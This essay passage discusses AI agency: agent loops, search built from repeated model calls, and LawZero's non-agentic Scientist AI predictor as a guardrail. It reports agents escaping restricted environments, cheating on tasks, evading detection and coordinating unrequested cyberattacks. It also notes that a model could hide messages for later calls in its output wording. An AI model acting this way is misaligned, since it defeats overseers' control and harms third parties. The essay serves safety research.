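One commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* found it more like a story than an argument, and rejected the idea that agency is separate from the power to optimize. The commenter argued that people have to think while they carry out a plan, so it is misleading to imagine a simple agent executing a finished plan. Veedrac replied that the model in the story produces actions one at a time, as the program requests them, and that thinking of a good next action still differs from taking it.

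Another commenter argued that most highly optimized outputs are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might take dangerous technology, but the result would only be a number on paper. Veedrac thought that the number was safe because a measurement leaves so little room for choice, and that most open-ended requests leave much more. A third reader could not follow the argument once the copies began to consider their role in a larger system, since the model was supposed to have no concept of itself. Veedrac answered that a prompt could describe that role, and a sensible continuation would take the description into account.

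The start of the story is now plausible, since language models can easily write a program that calls a language model. The rest is much less certain. Veedrac calls it pure coincidence that building a self-improving agent is such a good answer, because training never selected for answers so much better than its examples. By Millidge's reasoning about the textbook, an imitator should rarely give such answers. A program that tries many ideas and keeps what works could find them, but that program would be searching. The story is a good argument that a model without search can end up inside a system that searches, but a weak argument that the system would become powerful by itself.

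### Ordinary loops

Developers now build such systems on purpose and offer them as standard products, adding what Yudkowsky described as the one line of code between a plan and its execution. In an *agent loop*, a program gives the model a task, carries out the action specified in the model's output, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is finished. GPT-6 Astra can work through long tasks this way, using code, browsers and professional software, and can pass parts of them to other agents. OpenAI suggests wording for developers who want it to continue until it reaches the user's goal.

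A program can also search by repeatedly calling a policy that doesn't search. Suppose a model proposes three possible next steps each time the program calls it. If the program follows up every proposal for four steps, it makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 calls and produces 81 plans. It can then use another 81 calls to score the plans and choose the best one, even though no single call compares plans. Whether an adviser searches therefore depends on how people use the model as well as on the model itself.

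This kind of search is easier to supervise than search hidden inside a network. People can read the messages between calls, limit the number of steps and require approval before certain actions. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment. However, Millidge mentions that a model could hide information for its later calls in the wording of its output, though he doubts that ordinary training would easily produce this.

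Containment has already failed. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) discusses recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their restricted environments to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Some agents coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The behavior of agents that act over many steps is weak evidence about a model that answers one question and stops, but many of the products people build on such models are agents.

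### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a highly intelligent system that isn't an agent. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero argue that agency depends on what a system can do, how goal-directed it is and how intelligent it is. Their design, Scientist AI, limits the first two while making the system as intelligent as possible.

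The main component is a network called the Predictor, which estimates how likely events and statements are. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team that Bengio leads, describes training it to approximate the Bayesian posterior. This training is amortized inference in the original statistical sense. The training data also separates claims from facts. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe counts only as evidence that the company said so. The Predictor has to use everything else it has learned to estimate how likely the product is to be safe.

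The Predictor doesn't recommend actions, so another program has to turn a what-to-do question into requests for predictions. That program proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. For the driver in A, the program could list the thirteen routes to F and have the Predictor estimate how likely each is to get her there within 100 minutes. The program or the driver can then choose a route.

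This closely resembles Karnofsky's tool, with a trained network as the prediction function. The adviser as a whole still searches, but it does so in an outer program whose objective people can inspect and change. The second premise may be true of Scientist AI, since it compares actions after someone asks. Bengio is betting that the comparison is much less dangerous if the intelligent part has no stake in the result.

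Karnofsky's pseudocode did not specify whether the program scores an action or the effect of announcing it. Scientist AI addresses this with *consequence-invariant training*, which aims to keep the effects of a prediction from influencing how the Predictor learns. A false prediction that makes itself true, like telling a patient that death is unavoidable, should then give the Predictor no advantage.

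Bengio's team also offers a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor could get harmful actions approved only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that such patterns are rare before training, and the team argues that training does not directly encourage them.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the errors being uncoordinated. Suppose a harmful plan needs 20 separate forecasts to be far too low, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being so. The chance that all 20 are too low is 10⁻²⁰ if the errors are independent, but one in ten if they all come from one mistaken belief. Training data with a shared blind spot could cause such correlated errors even if the Predictor has no goal.

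There is no finished Scientist AI system to test yet. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate the core components at scale. In November, Be Giant still described the system as something the researchers were building.

One major use of a Scientist AI would be as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems do. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), a theoretical paper on filters for AI systems, shows that a Scientist AI can't reliably block every harmful prompt meant for a more powerful agent. It also raises the objection that if the Scientist AI is about as capable as the agent, there seems to be little reason to use the untrusted agent at all. The second objection has a partial answer, since judging a proposed plan is often easier than finding one, just as checking a solution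 to a Rubik's Cube is easier than solving it. The first is more serious, though a guardrail that stops most harmful requests would still be useful.

A second objection is that people can put the Predictor inside an agent. Bengio's team acknowledges that its guarantees don't prevent this. Planners need accurate forecasts of consequences, so a good Predictor could make an outer search with a bad objective far more effective. The guarantees would still remove the danger of a hidden goal in the network, but not the danger of a user with a harmful goal.

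It is also unclear how much science a system can do without choosing actions. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that designing experiments is a form of planning, because a scientist has to search for a setup whose results would distinguish between the hypotheses. He thought an AI that only interpreted data it had no part in collecting would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". Training might still produce an active scientist by accident, if that were a simple way to make good predictions. For Scientist AI, the outer program could propose experiments and the Predictor could forecast how informative each would be, so the planning would again happen outside the network. Most everyday advice needs no new experiments, so this objection matters mainly for research.
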